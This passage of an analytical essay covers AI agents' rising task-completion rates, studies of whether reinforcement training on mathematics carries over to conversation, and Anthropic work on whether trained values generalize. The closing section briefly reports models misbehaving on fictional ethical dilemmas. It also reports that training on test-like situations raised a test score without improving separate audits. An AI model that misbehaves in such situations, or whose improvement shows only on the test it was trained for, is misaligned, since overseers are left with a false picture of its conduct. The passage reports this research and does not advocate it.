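Difficulty is a more likely explanation. Monitoring mostly means recognising a known kind of fault, while serving code has to work efficiently with a large existing system. Task length also matters. Between March and October, agents' completion rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight, a similar gain in percentage points.

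None of this refutes the law, which is about how easily AI improves at a task, because 79% and 25% are levels of success. Testing the law would require measuring how success in each category changes over time, on tasks of similar length. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so even the rise since March may not be due to a change in ability alone.

Staff interviews fit the law better. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI researchers still criticised agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said people came up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in coming up with ideas would last.

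### From mathematics to conversation

If training on checkable tasks also improves other skills, laboratories may not need a reward for every skill. Patel says it is an open empirical question whether this happens. Patel sees a hint that carry-over is limited in a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models can get worse when given longer contexts than they were trained on. Patel admits that this may be reading too much into the remark. A failure at longer contexts also reveals little about skills of a different kind.

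*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested carry-over directly. Earlier comparisons usually changed both the training prompts and the reward, so they couldn't show which mattered. Yin and colleagues varied them separately, keeping the algorithm (PPO) and the number of prompts fixed. Each run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model without post-training, and made 15 passes over 5,000 prompts. A reward model scored whole responses without seeing a reference answer.

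In the table, HumanEval is a coding test. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use open-ended requests and measure how often a judge model prefers the policy's replies over a comparison model's. All results are percentages.

| Training prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer key | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
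| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, model verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with an answer key also improved conversation. It raised scores by 25.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 37.7 points on Arena-Hard, which is 45% and 71% of the gains from training on conversation directly (56.9 and 52.9 points). Training on conversation improved mathematics too. On MATH-500 it achieved 93% of the gain from training on mathematics, and on the harder AIME problems it achieved 61%.

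That result fits poorly with the law, because the policy learned almost as much mathematics as one trained with perfect marking. Most conversation prompts have no correct answer, and the reward model didn't check answers against a key. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correctness and good reasoning. The base model may also have had most of the ability already, so that almost any sensible reward could bring it out. In either case, the finding may not extend to mathematics that the base model can't yet do.

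More checkable training did not improve conversation further. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model built on the same base model, was trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts, drawn from many subjects. It scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0% on Arena-Hard, about the same as the run with 5,000 mathematics problems. This is some evidence for the kind of plateau Ord expects, but it covers only one small model size, and General-Reasoner's training differed in other ways.

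Longer replies don't fully explain the advantage of training on conversation. On a version of Arena-Hard that adjusts for length and formatting, conversation training still scored 77.0%, compared with 62.8% for mathematics training. A different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores, but conversation training still led on AlpacaEval 2, with 21.9% to 8.9%. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

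The 45% and 71% figures probably overstate how much good judgement carries over from mathematics. A base model often doesn't answer like an assistant, so part of the gain may come from learning to give a clear, complete reply. Wang and colleagues' mathematics game started from post-trained Qwen3 models and didn't improve their summaries. The methods differ, but this suggests that training on mathematics improves writing less once a model can already hold a conversation.

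The order of training also affects the scores. When Yin and colleagues took the model trained on conversation and trained it further on mathematics with an answer key, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, while its Arena-Hard score barely changed. In the opposite order, the model reached 83.2% on MATH-500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard, but only 48.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Mixing mathematics and conversation prompts and scoring both with the reward model gave 78.6% on MATH-500, 76.6% on Arena-Hard and 54.0% on AlpacaEval 2.

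All these tests used single replies of limited length from small models. Better scores on them don't establish that a model would give safer medical advice or make better decisions over a long project.

### Character and values

Whether a model's values carry over to new situations is a separate question from whether its skills do. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from acting. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

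Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found a case of narrow learning. Training directly on situations like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The training that generalized taught models to reason about dilemmas or explained why an AI should behave well. A developer who trained on the test-like situations and checked only the test score would have seen a clear improvement without knowing that the audit results were no better.
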